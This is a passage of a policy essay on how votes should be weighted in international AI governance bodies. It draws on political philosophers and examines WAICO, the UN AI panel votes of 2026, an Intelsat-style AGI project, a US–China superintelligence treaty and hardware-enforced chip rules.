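One argument for giving each state one vote is that states need protection from each other. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives. A slave with a kind master is unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. Pettit extends this idea to states, so that a small state is not free if a powerful neighbour could dictate its policies, even if the neighbour happens to leave it alone.

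Equal votes only partly solve this problem. A state with one vote among 193 can lose every ballot, and a majority can dominate a minority much as a powerful neighbour can. A veto protects a state better, but it may leave others exposed. Suppose an AI body required unanimity for every decision, and models trained in one state endangered people elsewhere. That state could veto any limit and keep its uncontrolled power over them. Freedom from domination is therefore a reason to restrain both majorities and states that host compute, but it does not establish which voting rule to use.

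The American philosopher Thomas Christiano defends state consent on other grounds. In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, Christiano (2015) calls a decision-making process legitimate if people have a moral duty to comply with its decisions because that process produced them, whatever their content. States can take on such duties by agreeing to treaties. He gives states a central role not for their own sake but because no other large institution is as directly accountable to ordinary people, and because they have built up legal and welfare systems that a poorly suited international rule could damage. He also thinks states should be free to try different solutions to global problems, since nobody knows which will work. Álvarez (2016) describes the result as a "Fair Democratic Association" of states, which Christiano considers more feasible than democratizing international institutions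 directly.

Christiano objects to equal votes for states because states differ so much in size, and because a majority could impose laws that do not fit a country's institutions. Weighting votes by population would solve only the first problem. If China and Vietnam decided jointly by a majority of their combined population, Vietnam could lose control of its own political system. Giving the two populations the same total number of votes would do little to protect Vietnam, and would threaten China's system as well. He therefore prefers agreements that each state negotiates and accepts for itself.

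Consent has limits in this account, because morality requires states to pursue some aims together, such as international security and the relief of severe poverty. A state may refuse an agreement that serves one of these aims only for a reason within reasonable disagreement, such as doubt that the agreement would work or the crushing burden it would impose. Rejecting overwhelming scientific evidence is not an acceptable reason, nor is wanting to benefit from other states' efforts without contributing. Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, allows other states to pressure a state that refuses unreasonably, and perhaps even to coerce it. On this view, a compute host could decline an AI treaty that it sincerely expected to make the world less safe, provided it proposed an alternative, but it could not decline in order to overtake rivals that were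 holding back.

This approach reduces the need for votes but does not remove it. Christiano leaves it to the community of states to judge whether a refusal is reasonable. His example is a government that denies climate change against the view of 97 per cent of well-informed scientists. Experts disagree much more about the dangers of advanced AI, so states would often have to decide together whose doubts were reasonable and would need a rule for doing so.

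Álvarez also argues that democracies are inherently biased towards their own citizens, which would make them poor guardians of shared aims. Christiano accepts that rich democracies have failed badly on development aid, farm subsidies and carbon emissions, but doubts that such failures are inevitable. He points to the protests against the Vietnam War and to countries that give much more aid than others. These examples show that voters can care about foreigners, but they are weaker evidence that voters would do so if limits on AI threatened jobs and investment at home.

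### Equal respect for peoples and persons

In *Democratic Representation within International Organizations*, the legal scholar Samantha Besson (2022) argues that governments take part in making international law as representatives of their peoples, who have to live under it, and have no claim to a vote in their own right. She therefore rejects the idea that one state, one vote is all that democracy between states requires, an idea she associates mostly with undemocratic governments. In her account, peoples should have equal political power and ultimate control over their representatives. Those representatives should be able to contest decisions in debate, and lawmaking should protect human rights.

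Besson argues, in her principle of equal political power, that no people should have significantly more power over the law than any other, but also that power "should be proportional to the size of each people". These requirements conflict for peoples as unequal in size as those of India and Tuvalu, because equal respect for peoples leads to equal votes, while equal respect for persons leads to votes by population. In practice, Besson treats the equality of states as the best available approximation to the equal representation of peoples, and would then correct for population with weighted votes or a double majority. This is a sensible compromise, but her principles do not determine how large the correction should be.

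Even the narrower aim of giving every person equal influence does not settle how votes should be weighted. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) acknowledges that the case for square root weights is "fragile" if opinion divides along national lines.

### Governments that do not represent their people

A population count works only if a government's vote is a fairly good guide to its people's interests. Suppose a decision would help or harm all *N* citizens of a country equally, and their government votes in their interest with probability *p*. On average, the government's vote then deserves the weight of

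*N* × *p* − *N* × (1 − *p*) = *N* × (2*p* − 1) people.

If the government always votes in its people's interests, *p* is 1 and the country should get the weight of its whole population. If it does so three times in four, the country should get half that weight, or 700 million for a population of 1.4 billion. If its votes are no better than coin tosses, they should get no weight, and if it usually votes against its people's interests, counting its votes makes the result worse.

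The same applies to elected governments, which also make mistakes and favour their supporters. Elections alone do not determine *p*, which also depends on the decision. A dictator has good reason to keep AI from helping terrorists create a pathogen, because a pandemic would threaten the regime too. The dictator's interests are likely to conflict with the public's on AI for surveillance or censorship. The same government might deserve its full weight on one decision and none on the next. An organization could hardly estimate *p* for every government and every decision, and members would fight over any attempt to grade them.

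Pettit instead distinguishes between states, holding that only those that represent their people can validly claim freedom from domination by others. *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges this restriction with good reason, because foreign control over a dictatorship gives its people a second master without removing the first. But this is a reason to protect the country from interference, for example by letting it leave the organization, not to give its ruler a large share of the votes on what happens in other countries.

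Besson suggests that organizations could require their members to be democratic, as the EU does. An AI body with this requirement would exclude China, one of the leading AI powers. She also proposes that cities and non-governmental organizations represent people alongside their governments. She acknowledges that most non-governmental organizations are unelected and that they differ greatly in money and influence. She says that city authorities in China are often elected, but this example is unconvincing because the Communist Party controls who can hold office there. Cities and non-governmental organizations could still raise interests that a government ignores, but it is hard to see how they could correct a population-weighted vote.

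### Power in proportion to stakes

The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that equal votes are fair only when people have roughly equal stakes. They propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake, in their sense, is how far a decision affects that person's interests, understood as human flourishing rather than money. Feeling strongly about a question does not by itself give someone a stake in it.

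The principle explains several familiar practices. Citizens have equal votes in national elections because such elections affect them all to a similar degree. Towns decide local matters because outsiders have little at stake in them, and individuals decide what to believe because nobody else has a comparable stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the principle also calls for some kind of world government, because many decisions now have worldwide consequences.

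Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that equal votes can be disrespectful when stakes are unequal, because people with little to lose can override those with a great deal to lose. In their example, three people vote on three proposals, each of which would greatly benefit a different person and slightly inconvenience the other two. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two votes to one. If votes follow stakes, all three pass, and each person gets the result that matters most to them.

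Brighouse and Fleurbaey also offer a mathematical argument. Let *I*ᵢ(*x*) measure how well person *i* fares under option *x*. In a choice between options *x* and *y*, that person's voting weight should be

*w*ᵢ = | *f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*)) |

The function *f* rises more slowly as people become better off, so the same gain counts for more if it goes to someone who is badly off. The table applies one such function, the square root, to a plan that would benefit two well-off people and harm a third who is badly off.

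| Person | Well-being without the plan | Well-being with the plan | Change | Voting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 121 | +21 | 11 − 10 = 1 |
| B | 100 | 121 | +21 | 11 − 10 = 1 |
| C | 16 | 1 | −15 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

With equal votes, the plan passes by two to one. It also passes, by 42 to 15, if votes are proportional to the size of each change alone. With the weights in the table, it fails by three to two because C's loss outweighs the combined gains of A and B.

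If everyone votes in their own interests, the option with a majority of these weights always has the higher total of *f*(*I*). Each person's weight equals their gain or loss after applying *f*, so the side with more total weight also has more to gain or lose. A vote is still necessary because an organizer may know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer.

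The result depends on a threshold of one half. If a plan needed two thirds of the weight, people with less at stake could block it even though its benefits exceeded its harms. The theorem also concerns voting weight, which can differ from voting power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that a voter with one vote can have no power against three voters with two votes each, much as Luxembourg had none in the early Council of Ministers. They consider the difference between weight and power unimportant in large electorates, but that reasoning would not cover an AI body with a few heavily weighted members.

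The theorem is about individuals but can be extended to states. If everyone in a country is on the same side, the country's weight should be the sum of its citizens' stakes, which is its population multiplied by the average stake per person. Weighting votes by population is therefore correct when the average stake is the same in every country. Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from his theory of fair negotiation, holding that a larger population gives a state greater stakes but more wealth does not.

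### Why contributors need not gain

Some older voting systems let only property owners vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey trace this partly to a belief that politics concerned only taxpayers. Contributors to international organizations make much the same argument today. But if someone's stake is how much a decision affects them, people who contribute nothing may have the largest stake.

Suppose an AI body had to decide how quickly companies could introduce a system that replaces call-centre workers. A poor country with a million such workers might pay nothing to the body and host no data centres. It could still have more at stake than a host country whose companies expected higher profits, because losing a job usually harms a worker more than a dividend helps a shareholder. People in the host country would have something at stake too, such as jobs in its AI industry. The host's stakes would also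 be measured by the effect on people, and owning the chips would not add to them.

Expertise would not entitle a state to extra votes either. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that experts may know which policies will work, but this does not give them a right to represent other people's interests. Experts should instead gain influence by persuading those who vote. Seats for the "most advanced" states, like those on the IAEA's Board, would therefore need another justification.

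In international negotiations, the states with less at stake tend to have more power. Christiano observes that the side with less to lose from failure can hold out longer and so gets better terms. Among equals, this advantage is often offset because people put less effort into negotiations that matter little to them. Rich states, however, can afford to bargain hard even when they have little at stake. They send large teams of lawyers and economists to trade conferences, while some poor states can barely afford a single delegate. Christiano thinks that coalitions of developing countries have helped, although the poorest states have sometimes felt badly represented by coalitions led by Brazil, China and India.

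### Who measures a stake

The formula for voting weights requires a separate calculation for each pair of options. If an AI body were deciding whether to ban a model, license it or leave it alone, a member could need a different weight in each of the three comparisons. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that this is often impractical and offer the principle as a guideline.

Angell and Huseby support a similar principle but think an official body might find it very hard to collect the data. They also consider whether rich people would gain extra votes through their many investments. They reply that interests in housing, the environment or a traditional way of life also count, and that the strength of an interest has no fixed relation to the money at stake. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence in total than some poor people.

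This answer assumes that somebody measures stakes impartially. If members of an AI body reported their own, each would have a reason to exaggerate, and rich states could do so most convincingly. They could commission studies of lost investment and national security risks, while a poor state might have no reliable estimate of the jobs it stood to lose. A powerful state could also create a stake by building data centres that depended on the rule under discussion. If independent experts checked the claims, states would compete to choose the experts.

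One way to limit exaggeration is to give each voter a fixed budget of votes to divide between decisions. A state that claimed a huge stake in one decision would have fewer votes for the rest. The political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed a version of this for individuals. Angell and Huseby object that a fixed budget treats votes as valuable in themselves, whereas the purpose of votes is to give people control over their own lives. Someone deeply affected by many decisions would have no more votes than someone hardly affected by them. If the voters were states, the founders would also have to decide whether India's budget should be larger than Tuvalu's, so they would still have to choose between counting states equally and counting people.

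A rougher solution is to give votes to groups. The Seabed Authority, for example, has a chamber for countries whose exports could suffer from seabed mining. The Authority does not have to calculate each country's loss, and a country in the chamber gains no votes by exaggerating its own. However, founders have to choose the groups in advance. The Authority's founders could foresee that new mines would lower metal prices, but the founders of an AI body would probably find it harder to predict which countries AI will harm most.

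Members would also have to agree on how much priority to give the badly off. Angell and Huseby argue that a democracy should decide such questions of justice collectively, and that building one answer into the voting weights removes the question from the vote. This is a serious problem for an organization whose member states have very different ideas of justice. They also object that a badly-off person could get a large weight on a decision that hardly affects him, but this seems to misread the formula. The weight depends on how much the two options differ for that person, so it is normally small when the decision barely changes his situation.

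Future generations cannot vote, although decisions about AI may affect them more than anyone alive. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would entrust the interests of future people to the electorate as a whole. In an AI body the voters would be governments, and many governments plan no further ahead than the next election. The interests of future people would therefore be a reason to limit what any majority could decide, however votes were weighted.

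### Judging the institution as a whole

In 2006, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard of legitimacy for international institutions that does not prescribe voting weights. They thought state consent was too weak a test, and that the democratic standards people apply to states were unrealistic for them. *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* (Karlsson Schaffer, 2010), a critique of their standard, lists its main elements. Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. The institution must make enough information available for people to judge and challenge its conduct, and it must meet certain substantive conditions, such as not violating basic human rights. Buchanan and Keohane also include among these conditions doing better than feasible alternatives and keeping to its own stated goals and procedures.

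An institution that meets this standard deserves support even if it is not fully just. The standard could therefore permit unequal votes, and perhaps even a veto. The creditors' case for extra votes in the IMF and the great powers' case for vetoes in the Security Council are most plausible in this form, as arguments that the organization would achieve little without those states.

The same reasoning is a better argument for giving extra votes to states that host compute than the claim that owning chips entitles them to more. Other states could have good reason to grant the votes if an AI body would otherwise fail. But the votes would be a concession, and the reason for them would disappear if the hosts would have joined on fairer terms or if frontier compute moved elsewhere. Christiano similarly accepts more inequality than differences in stakes would justify if the international community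 needs it to make good decisions efficiently.

Powerful states can exploit this standard because they help determine which alternatives are feasible. A state can threaten to stay out of any body that denies it a veto, then defend the veto by arguing that no body could exist without it. The other members should therefore test such threats against the state's past behaviour. The United States, for instance, accepted an equal vote on the IAEA's Board and stayed in Intelsat after losing its majority there.

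The condition about democratic consent requires only democratic states to consent, so an AI body could be legitimate by this standard even if China refused to join. But that body might do little to limit the risks from frontier models.

The philosopher David Lefkowitz agrees that good results can partly justify an institution. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016), he argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy even if they are undemocratic and did not arise from free and fair agreement. He also argues that the world does not yet need global democracy, because countries are not yet so interdependent that their citizens can treat one another justly only under a common legal order that greatly reduces state sovereignty. This argument could be weaker for frontier AI if a mistake in one country could cause a catastrophe in every country.

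### What people and governments accept

Whether a rule is justified differs from whether people believe it is. In *Representation and Governance in International Organizations*, Rapkin, Strand and Trevathan (2016) use "process legitimacy" to mean members' belief that an organization's procedures are fair and consistent and therefore deserve compliance. They argue that members who see representation as flawed are likely to doubt the organization's other decisions too.

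But people can accept a rule for poor reasons. Peters found that even opponents of the EU's double majority came to use Germany's language of equality. Their use of that language does not prove that the rule treats citizens equally.

In a survey experiment published in 2022, Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera showed people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States hypothetical designs for the UN that varied at random on nine features. The researchers found widespread support for keeping or increasing the UN's authority over its members, and for giving control to bodies that represent citizens more directly. Preferences also depended on whether a reform would give the respondent's own country more or less influence.

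That last finding makes it harder to read the results as a judgement about fairness. Randomly varying the features shows which ones change people's choices but not why, and some respondents may have favoured their own country. None of the six countries is a microstate, and supporting a stronger UN in a survey requires no sacrifice. People might also be more cautious about AI, where binding decisions could affect their country's security and leading companies.

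Treaties are evidence of what governments accept when the consequences are real. In *Insuring the Weak*, Benjamin Daßler, Tim Heinkelmann-Wild and Martijn Huysmans analysed the founding treaties of international organizations. They report in their summary for The Loop that vetoes and exit clauses were more common when the founders differed more in power.

Their explanation is that powerful states offer these safeguards to persuade weaker ones to join. When governments negotiated the IMF's rules, an adviser to the US State Department wrote that small countries' freedom to withdraw "acts as a brake" on the larger members' use of their votes. This supports the explanation in one important case, but the general pattern is a correlation, and founders who differ in power may differ in other ways. The pattern also shows only what weaker states were willing to sign, and a state may accept a bad voting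 rule because staying out would be worse.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey give another reason why the right to leave should not be treated as a substitute for votes. Leaving shows that a member is dissatisfied, but reveals much less about what it wants than taking part in the decision would. They think exit works best as a threat that makes others listen. In an AI body, that threat would be strong coming from a compute host but weak coming from a microstate, which would still be exposed to the effects of frontier AI after it left.

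Daßler and his colleagues worry that declining powers now use vetoes and exit to extort concessions from organizations or sabotage them. They suggest compensating both declining and rising powers with privileges such as special vetoes, while increasing the penalties for powerful members that leave. This might keep such states in an organization, and it would be easier to justify by Buchanan and Keohane's standard than by any principle of equal respect. For an AI body, the penalties would matter at least as much as the privileges, because a host that had a veto and could leave without penalty could block limits for years, then leave as soon as the others found a way around the veto.

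## Voting rules in existing and proposed AI bodies

Most of the world's frontier compute is in the United States and China, so their ability to act outside an AI body limits what any such body can do. In July 2026 China founded an AI organization in which it and Brunei each have one vote. The United States has not joined it and has voted against non-binding AI measures at the UN. Most researchers who propose stronger bodies reject equal votes and would give one or both countries a majority or a veto.

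### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be headquartered in the city. Besides China, the signatories included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that ten were African and twelve Asian. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

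By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it still needed at least two more.

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law, has published a commentary on the agreement's main articles. WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching supply and demand among members, helping them build AI capacity, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development. None of these functions would let it inspect a data centre or stop a company from training a model. Magliveras thinks WAICO could still issue binding rules without a new treaty, but that would go well beyond its mostly coordinating functions.

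A Council of all members makes decisions. It needs a quorum of two thirds of the membership and must first try to reach consensus. If every effort to do so fails, a decision requires the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting. The table applies these rules to organizations of different sizes. The last row is for an organization that every UN member has joined.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed at the quorum | Votes needed if all members vote | Votes against that block if all members vote |
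|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |
| 193 | 129 | 86 | 129 | 65 |

Magliveras puts the minimum for 29 members at 13 votes, but 13 out of 20 is only 65 per cent, so the correct number is 14. The minimum would be lower if the Council followed the General Assembly and did not count abstentions as votes. If 20 members attended and 8 abstained, 8 of the remaining 12 votes would be enough. The Council has not yet adopted rules of procedure, which would normally settle this.

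He also points out that WAICO could begin work with only three members, and warns that one vote might then carry a decision. That could happen only if two members attended and one abstained, because one vote out of two is not a majority. But his broader concern is reasonable, since the first states to ratify could adopt the rules of procedure, set the scale of contributions and decide on membership applications before most signatories had a vote. The signatories can avoid this by ratifying quickly, and the early members have a reason to be accommodating, because an organization of three would be of little use to China.

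China would have no formal privilege. With 29 members voting, any ten could block a decision that China wanted, so the ten African signatories could do it alone. Twenty other members could pass a decision that China opposed. China has roughly 3,000 times as many people as Brunei, and the difference in frontier compute is even greater, but each country would have one vote.

Contributions will be unequal, because the Council will base them on the classes members already belong to in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. It may also consider each member's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can also take money from companies, individuals and governments if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organization's aims. Magliveras presumes that "governments" means those of non-members. If so, it is unclear whether the same conditions would apply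 to a large gift from China.

The most likely objection to WAICO is that China will control it regardless of the votes. China proposed the organization and will host it, and it has more AI expertise to offer than almost any other member. The "invisible weighting" that Steinberg describes in the trade system had similar causes. However, two thirds of WAICO's members can overrule China, and any member can leave with a year's notice. These rules protect members against unwelcome decisions, but they do less for a poor member that depends on Chinese models or training programmes and would lose them by leaving.

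Western governments had already set some rules for AI in their own organizations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI in 2019. Each member has one vote and decisions require mutual agreement, though a member can abstain without blocking the others. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened for signature a convention on AI, which needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council members. According to Magliveras, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it by the summer of 2026 and none had ratified it.

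### What the UN's AI bodies can decide

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) lists the resolution as adopted without a vote. The EU welcomed the consensus, and the Group of 77 and China called for the full inclusion of developing countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

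The Panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and do not represent states. Under the UN General Assembly's resolution, the Panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It issues one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add briefs on particular themes. It presents the report to the Global Dialogue and also updates the Assembly up to twice a year, as CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* explains. The Dialogue, which first met in July 2026, is a forum for governments and others to discuss policy and look for common ground. Neither body can oblige a state or a company to do anything.

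Because these bodies cannot bind anyone, the choice of experts and the wording of reports matter more than voting thresholds. The Panel's members have to agree on what the evidence shows, but the resolution's summary of their task does not include a procedure for doing so. When the Assembly appointed them, Britain urged them to decide how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedure. If every expert had to approve each sentence, any one of the 40 could remove a finding. A majority rule would allow stronger findings, but governments could more easily dismiss them as one side's opinion.

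### Two recorded votes in 2026

The consensus of 2025 ended in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Assembly's appointment of the 40 experts whom the Secretary-General had recommended. In November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes all 193 members, voted on a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. The February figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, and the November figures from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release.

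| Decision | In favour | Against | Abstentions | No vote recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing the Panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | 72 |
| Draft on AI governance, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | 10 |

Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives 42 abstentions in November but the same numbers for and against. The difference does not affect the result because abstentions do not count.

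In February only Paraguay and the United States voted against appointing the experts. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links with Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not oppose that expert alone.

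America's allies mostly backed the Panel. Cyprus spoke in support of it on behalf of the EU and other countries, including Canada, Israel, South Korea and Switzerland. The United States lost the vote 117 to 2 and could not block the appointments. It also had little need to block them, because the experts cannot regulate American companies.

Russia's November draft, also non-binding, was more divisive. It would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI and development, and it covers support for the Panel and the Dialogue. According to Kommersant, one of its 13 points calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft.

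The draft's opponents gave different reasons. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, argued that it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions there had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had mainly procedural objections. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the draft. Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat at the UN, dismissed such reasons as pretexts for delay and said the supporters wanted a digital future free of dictates from certain states and corporations.

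Russia succeeded because the UN counts only votes for and against. Its 79 supporters were 41 per cent of the membership, but 58 per cent of the 136 members that voted for or against, which was enough because the Second Committee decides by simple majority. A two-thirds majority would have required 91 votes. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December, and can pass it with the same votes unless members first decide by a simple majority that it needs two thirds. The opponents could win that procedural vote if most of the abstaining states joined them, but there is little reason to try because the text has no legal force.

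The vote also makes it doubtful that equal voting would give control of an AI body to a united bloc of developing countries. The Group of 77 now has more than 130 members, so dozens of them cannot have supported the draft. Low attendance does not explain this, because the committee passed a text on trade and development by 134 votes to 3 at the same meeting. Zambia abstained on the AI draft because developing countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue. Mexico, which voted in favour, wanted the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue respected. Zambia was evidently more concerned about funding for participation than about an equal vote, since a state that cannot afford to send experts to the discussions has little influence on what it later votes on.

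### The American and Chinese positions

The American government objects to international authority over AI as such. During the dispute over the Panel, its delegate told the Assembly, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," the Inquirer reported. She was referring to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and she complained that the experts had not been selected transparently. Secretary-General António Guterres had chosen them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies.

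The United States took a similar line on military AI. It voted for a UN resolution on the subject in 2024, but in 2025 it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against a similar one. In the explanation quoted in Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States warned of a regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution did not create such a regime, so the United States was objecting to what the resolution might lead to.

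The present American administration objects that authoritarian governments might outvote democracies, and it also objects to central control of any kind. Weighted votes or an American veto would solve the first problem but not the second, so the United States would probably need some reason to join other than more votes.

The Chinese government wants a large role for developing countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called WAICO an answer to "the call of the Global South" at the conference where he announced it. At the UN, China asked the new Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Guterres, who also spoke at Xi's conference, argued that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation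 needed a say.

China's support for equal votes is unusual for a country with so much frontier compute, since rich and powerful states generally prefer weighted votes. China may support them partly because it expects to win many of the votes. It also risks little, because WAICO has no power over Chinese data centres and the UN's AI bodies only advise. In the Security Council, where decisions bind, China keeps its veto. It might not accept one vote among 193 in a body that could limit its training runs.

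### A shareholders' vote for building AGI

Some researchers have proposed bodies that could make decisions of this kind. In *Intelsat for AGI* (January 2026), Forethought describes an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The project is modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organization in which the United States began with a majority of the votes. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other founding states 15 per cent, and states in good standing 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent would be for later buyers.

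The reasoning is that the United States might be able to build AGI without partners, so it is unlikely to join a project that others could take over. Its partners would have less than an equal say, but more than in a purely American project. A two-thirds threshold for major decisions is meant to keep the United States from deciding everything alone with its majority.

Whether this safeguard works depends on who buys the last 23 per cent. If companies bought all of it and their shares carried no votes, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes. The American share of the votes would then be 52/77, or 67.5 per cent, just over two thirds. The table shows the effect on voting power, measured by the normalized Banzhaf index, assuming each group votes as a block.

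| Group | Equity | Voting power if all equity votes | Voting weight if later buyers have no votes | Voting power if later buyers have no votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 60% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Other founders | 15% | 20% | 19.5% | 0% |
| States in good standing | 10% | 0% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Later buyers | 23% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The United States could also exceed two thirds at the start, before anyone had bought the remaining equity, unless unsold equity counted towards the total.

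Even when all the equity carries votes, the states in good standing have no power as a group. The United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds. Their 10 points are not enough to close that gap, and they are not needed if either the founders or the buyers agree. Like Luxembourg in the original Council of Ministers, they could affect a decision only if the founders or the buyers were divided. If American companies bought the 23 per cent with full voting rights and sided with their government, the two would have 75 per cent and would not need any other state's votes.

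The simplest fix is to attach votes to slightly more than one percentage point of the equity sold later, and to sell that portion to other states. Alternatively, the United States could start with 51 per cent and the other founders with 16, which would leave the American share of votes at 66.2 per cent even if no later buyer could vote. But the United States could then surely find a partner with the extra third of a percentage point it needed. Reserving for other governments all the voting shares in the 23 per cent would protect the founders more.

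Requiring a minimum number of founders to approve major decisions would protect the founders better than any change to the equity. Forethought's summary of the plan includes such a rule, with a threshold of two thirds, but the draft treaty does not. If there were nine founders, the United States would have to persuade five of the others, however much equity it controlled. The rule would create a double majority much like "count and account". Without it, the founders' protection would depend on a percentage that a sale of shares could change.

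The most serious objection is that an AI body might be unable to correct its early decisions. The members of the first Intelsat could renegotiate its terms later and correct a poor choice of satellite with the next one. But if the first AGI gave its owners a lasting economic or military lead, later decisions might not matter, and a promise of more votes in the future would be worth little.

The reply is that the same danger would be greater in a project run by one government or company, where other states would have no votes. That is a good reason for American allies to prefer the plan to an American project, but it is much less persuasive to China, which would probably see a project with an American majority as a rival to beat. The American government may also be hard to persuade. It would have little to fear from authoritarian members, but a single AGI project is a form of the centralized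 control it opposes.

### A council of two

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The draft would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computing, require monitoring of large groups of AI chips, and restrict research that could get around the limits. Its council would start with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus.

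Scher and colleagues choose these two because an agreement would fail if either stayed out. They lead in frontier AI, they do not trust each other, and each could undo a halt by continuing alone. Requiring consensus prevents either from using the council to weaken the other. Simple majority voting would also require both to agree, since the council has only two members.

The draft sets the limits on computing in the agreement itself, so either the United States or China could veto a change and the limits would stay. Consensus therefore helps keep a halt in place, but it also makes the halt hard to tighten. As methods improve, developers need less computing to reach the same capability, so a limit that is safe today could become too loose in a few years. Scher and colleagues recognize that such advances could make the agreement less effective. Either country could then block a lower limit,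 even if the existing one had become dangerous. The drafters could avoid this by having the limit fall every year unless both countries agreed to stop it, much as the coffee agreement recalculates votes without new negotiations.

A council that needs the violator's consent cannot punish a violation, which is the problem Baruch tried to solve in 1946. The other country's effective sanction is to resume its own development or take other measures outside the council. It needs early evidence of the breach to do this, so inspections should not require a new council decision each time.

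The other 191 UN members would begin with no votes. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, but a catastrophe from superintelligence would also harm the rest. By the standard of Brighouse and Fleurbaey, those people have as much at stake as Americans and Chinese do. The agreement would also need support from some of the excluded countries. The most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan, and their manufacturers depend on machines from the Netherlands, so a halt would be much harder to monitor if Taiwan and the Netherlands refused to support it.

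Defenders can answer that everyone benefits from a halt, and that getting 193 states to agree could take too long to avert the danger. This justifies letting two states start a halt, but not giving them permanent control over when it ends, since that decision would affect every country and there should be more time to make it. One solution would be to let the two governments impose or tighten limits on themselves, but require a wider body's consent to lift them. China and the United States might object that this gives other countries a say over their industries, though the wider body could only keep in place limits that both had already accepted.

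Neither government's public position is close to this proposal. China presents AI mainly as a means of development that more countries should share, while the United States wants to lead the technology and rejects central control of it. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist. If it appeared, it would probably be because the two governments had come to see AI as more dangerous, and they would then care less about the voting rule than about whether they could check on each other.

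### Signatures on a chip

Votes usually need governments to carry them out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie (June 2025), considers a system in which hardware would do so. Each AI chip would have a secure processor that checked tasks against an agreed set of rules, and the chip would run only tasks that followed them. Chips would accept an update to the rules only if it had the right cryptographic signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

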